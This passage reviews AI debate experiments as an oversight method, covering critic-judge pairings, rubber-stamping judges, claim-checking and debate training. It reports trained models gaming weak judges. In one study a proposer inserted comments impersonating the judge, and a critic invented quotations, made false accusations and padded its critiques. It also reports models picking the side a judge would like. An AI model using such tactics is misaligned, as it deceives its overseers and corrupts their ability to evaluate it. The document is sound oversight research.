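
### The critic's reasons or its verdict

The critic gives the judge a verdict and reasons for it. The verdict alone could be valuable because it comes from a stronger model that has just examined the solution. The preprint includes the critics' error rates, so we can calculate how a judge would have scored by always copying the critic's verdict.

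| Pairing | Judge sees solution only | Judge copies the critic's verdict | Judge reads the full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, logic | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Opus, logic | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Larger Qwen pair, code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss, code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Smaller Qwen pair, code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge would have gained nearly as much by copying the critic, and slightly more on code. In the other two, the critic was only as good as the judge or worse, so the judge had little to gain by listening to it. Elasky and colleagues similarly conclude that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does and the judge checks what the critic tells it.

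The preprint is somewhat inconsistent about the role of judges' own checking. Claude Opus reviewed the judges' correct verdicts for signs of independent work. In the pairings where debate helped, judges did such work in at least 78% of the reviewed verdicts in every format. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, possibly because the critic's presence led the judge to stop checking. Nobody compared Opus's labels with a person's. The larger Qwen judge also checked its correct verdicts 99% of the time in consultancy, so the amount of checking can't explain why debate helped it.

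In the June post, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly agreed with the critic without checking the solution, despite instructions to verify it themselves. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Recall fell from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pair.

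These falls are consistent with rubber-stamping but don't prove it. A judge that always copied the critic would score 0 when the critic was wrong, and these judges did far better. Critics also tend to be wrong on hard problems, where the judge would probably do worse even without a critic. In every pairing, the judge and critic come from the same model family, so they may make the same mistakes. To measure the critic's influence, an experimenter would have to compare the judge's verdicts on the same solutions with and without the critic.

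To separate the effect of the critic's verdict from that of its reasons, the experimenter would also need a condition in which the judge sees only "I disagree." Neither the post nor the preprint reports one. Even in the shortest format with a critic, the judge sees the critic's reasoning along with its verdict. The transcript about the tree shows that reasons can help a judge find a mistake it had missed. It is still unknown how often this happens, or how often the judge would have reached the same verdict after seeing only the disagreement.

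### Stronger judges and further speeches

If debate helps because the critic has an advantage over the judge, a better judge should gain less from it. Elasky and colleagues tested this on the code tasks by replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the proposer and critic. The judge's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 after debate, so debate's lead shrank from 14 points to 3.

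Some of the original lead also came from the instructions. The judge had instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and other instructions, the smaller judge did better after consultancy, and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points, which they treat as the more reliable estimate for the original pairing. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

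Extra computation did not explain the gain on code. When Elasky and colleagues used two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, the larger Qwen pair's score did not detectably change and the smaller pair's fell by 5.6 points.

The speeches after the critic's opening added almost nothing. In the three pairings from the preprint where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems. On logic with the Gemini models, the full debate cost an estimated $0.49 per problem, compared with $0.13 for the critic's opening and the judge's verdict. Someone who only wants one verdict per problem would do better to ask for a single critique.

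### Checking only a few claims

A small experiment in 2026 suggests that letting a judge check a few of the disputed facts can make things worse. The experimenter used a model to write descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which had the descriptions, then debated each question, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge didn't have the descriptions, but it could ask another copy of Llama that did whether the text supported particular claims from the debate.

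| Questions the judge could ask | Debates the wrong side won, 70B judge | Debates the wrong side won, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The larger judge got 6 of 318 debates wrong with no questions and 30 of 318 with two questions. In a smaller test where it could ask 20 questions, it got none of 39 wrong.

The experimenter read the debates that judges decided correctly without asking questions but incorrectly when they could ask them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the checker had rejected a claim from the honest side that was true or nearly true. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that someone had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and mentioned no dispute, but the checker answered no. These errors may come more from the set-up than from debate itself.

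The smaller judge's mistakes are more worrying. In about 80% of its cases, it checked a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side and trusted that side's conclusion. A puzzle judge could make the same mistake by confirming that Olivia lies and then accepting that she must be the spy. Checking helps only if the judge checks a step that the conclusion depends on.

### Debaters' own beliefs

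In most debate experiments, the debater with the wrong answer counts as the dishonest one. But a debater that mistakenly believes its answer isn't lying, and may argue for it as well as an honest opponent would. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines whether models argue better for what they believe.

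The experiment began with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, answered each one five times, and a model's most common answer counted as its belief. Dropping every question on which any model changed its answer after rewording left 145. The models then debated one another in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with three turns each.

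The models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. This partly supports the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, although nobody could say which answers to these questions were true.

In some debates, a model read a description of the judge before choosing its side. The researchers had written the description to conflict with the model's belief, and models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to like. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the arguments against the model's beliefs as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. A judge who rewarded well-made arguments would therefore tend to reward the ones the debater didn't believe.

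The judge also favoured the second debater when that debater could read the first one's argument before replying. Experimenters can avoid this by having both sides write at the same time and then swapping the order in which the judge reads the speeches. Elasky and colleagues' debaters also wrote at the same time, but the judge always read the critic's speech after the proposer's, which may have given the critic some extra influence.

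### Training debaters to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and a model trained to win might argue differently from one that follows instructions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions and found that this made model judges more accurate. Training consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent did not make judges more accurate.

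Google DeepMind researchers have since tried this on mathematics with stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it does more of whatever earns a reward. A weaker model acted as judge and provided the reward. This risks reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to win the judge's approval without doing the task better.

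One model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. This made Bob a true adversary, because he gained whenever the judge rejected an answer, whether or not it was correct. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress but not to calculate these rewards.

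| Source of the reward | Alice's best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Judge, with Bob | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding Bob raised Alice's best accuracy by only about two points, which closed 45% of the gap to training on the correct answers. The larger difference came later in training, when Alice's reward without Bob kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak, which is useful when nobody has the correct answers needed to tell when to stop training.

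Bob learned to win rather than to criticise honestly. In one version, he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode that instruction. Late in training he rarely conceded, instead pointing out steps that Alice had skipped or quibbling about the wording of the problem. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), the proposer's accuracy rose too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

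Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under 50 words. Against this judge, Bob bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accusing her of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found. In their study, critics could agree with a right answer and seldom invented objections on logic tasks, so a proposer had little to rebut. A reply may be more valuable when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't detect the bluff alone.

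The set-up also made Bob's job harder in one way. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. So even when Bob found a real flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem to reach a verdict.

In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the truth, whether that meant defending Alice's solution or attacking it. He improved only slowly. When they instead trained him to give the verdict himself, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, which suggests that recognising a wrong answer was much easier for him to learn than convincing the judge.
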